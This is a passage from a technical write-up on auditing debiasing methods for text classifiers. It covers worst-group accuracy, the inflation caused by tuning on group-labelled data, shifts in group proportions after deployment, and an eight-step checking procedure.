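Without debiasing, the classifier was about 97% accurate on data like the training set, but only about 47% accurate on its worst group. SoftConn, a debiasing method, raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 5 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Another method, LfF, raised it by about 4 points, but ordinary accuracy fell to about 62%. LfF+BE, a variant of LfF, did worse than no debiasing on both measures, with only about 35% accuracy on the worst group. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026)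 similarly reports that on UrbanCars, an image dataset with two built-in shortcuts, most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same representations. Every comparison of debiasing methods should therefore include a classifier without debiasing.

When Serrano and colleagues made single words less predictive in SNLI, two-word phrases became more predictive. This is the nearest evidence for text, but it is a change in the data and does not show that a classifier switched to the phrases.

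An auditor can look for a second shortcut by dividing each group again. In the earlier example with concepts that occur together, 30 of the 100 negative food reviews mention a previous visit. Repair A gets 86 of the 100 right, which could mean 18 of those 30 (60%) and 68 of the other 70 (97%). An auditor who saw only the 86% would miss a serious weakness. But dividing by two concepts and the label produces eight groups, and the smallest in that example has only six reviews, so one mistake would change its accuracy by 17 points. For rare combinations, writing new texts is more practical than searching for existing ones.

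### Tuning on the groups

Developers usually try many settings of a debiasing method, and for most published methods they choose between them using texts with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that virtually all the methods they reviewed used group labels this way, including those that train without them. If a developer picks the setting with the highest worst-group accuracy on these texts and then reports that same accuracy, the reported figure will be too high.

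Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% in the worst group, and each is scored on the same 100 texts from that group. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because different settings tend to fail on the same texts. A separate test set avoids this inflation, as long as nobody uses it to make further choices.

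Model selection becomes unreliable when there are few minority texts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs for image classifiers using small datasets with very strong correlations, which they kept in the validation data used for tuning. The shortage of minority examples made it hard to select a good model. They argue that earlier evaluations overestimated how well such repairs work in practice because the repairs were tuned on data with plenty of minority examples. Finding the groups automatically did not solve this, since the tool they tried struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

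Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any task label, is a common fallback that requires no concept labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses it to select models when group labels are missing. This metric would be of little use for the restaurant reviews. Before the repair, the classifier gets 88.7% of the positive reviews and 86.5% of the negative ones right, so neither figure suggests a shortcut. Repair A raises worst-class accuracy by only one point, but worst-group accuracy by 16.

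### Changes after deployment

High worst-group accuracy helps protect a classifier's overall accuracy when the proportions of the groups change. Suppose we use the classifiers on another website, where 400 of 1,000 reviews are complaints about food, 100 praise a meal, 300 are positive without mentioning food and 200 are negative without mentioning it. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the unrepaired classifier's overall accuracy falls from 87.8% to 78.2%, while Repair A's falls only from 87.6% to 86.9%.

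The calculation assumes that each group still contains the same kind of text. But complaints about food might concern overcooked steaks on the old site and cold deliveries on the new one. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this kind of change by re-splitting standard benchmarks so that the minority examples in training no longer resembled those in the test set. Existing methods, including group DRO, did badly on the new splits.

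Jo and colleagues extend group DRO to account for changes within each group. They allow for larger changes in smaller groups, in proportion to 1/√n for a group with n training examples, because a few examples are a poor guide to the rest of the group. Their method held up better in the new tests. Someone still has to guess how large a change to allow for, and the method cannot account for a group absent from the training data.

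### A checking procedure

An auditor can apply these checks in the following order. A repair that fails one of them needs more work before the next.

1. Write down the lowest acceptable accuracy for any group and the largest acceptable Bias@C before seeing any results. Set aside test texts that play no part in the repair or the tuning, and check their concept labels by hand. The test set fails if its smallest group is too small to detect a difference that matters. For a margin of 3 points at 70% accuracy, that means fewer than about 900 texts.

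2. Measure the unrepaired classifier in every group, and compare its minority-group accuracy with that of a clean classifier. Then edit the concept out of a sample of texts and make an unrelated edit of similar length to the same texts. If the classifier matches the clean one and the two kinds of edit have similar effects, the case for a repair fails, because there is no sign of a shortcut.

3. Apply the repair to the clean classifier. The method fails if that classifier becomes less accurate or begins to respond to the concept.

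4. Repair the original classifier and compare every group before and after, on the same texts. The repair fails if the worst group has not improved by more than chance would explain, or if any group is below the limit from step 1. With a limit of 80%, Repair B fails in all four groups.

5. Calculate Bias@C with its margin of error. The repair fails if the whole range lies outside the limit. If the range only crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more texts. With a limit of 5 points, Repair A's score of 3, give or take 10, is inconclusive.

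6. Repeat the edits from step 2 on the repaired classifier. The repair fails if removing the concept still changes the predictions clearly more than the unrelated edit does. For a concept that the task requires, such as negation, use texts where the concept is present and its usual label is wrong, and count a high error rate there as the failure.

7. Repeat the group comparison for other concepts, including any that turn up in a search of the repaired classifier's mistakes. The repair fails if accuracy in one of these new groups has dropped by more than chance would explain, because the classifier may have exchanged one shortcut for another.

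8. After deployment, label a fresh sample of real texts at regular intervals, with extra effort to find the rare groups. The classifier fails if its worst group drops below the limit, even when average accuracy has not changed.
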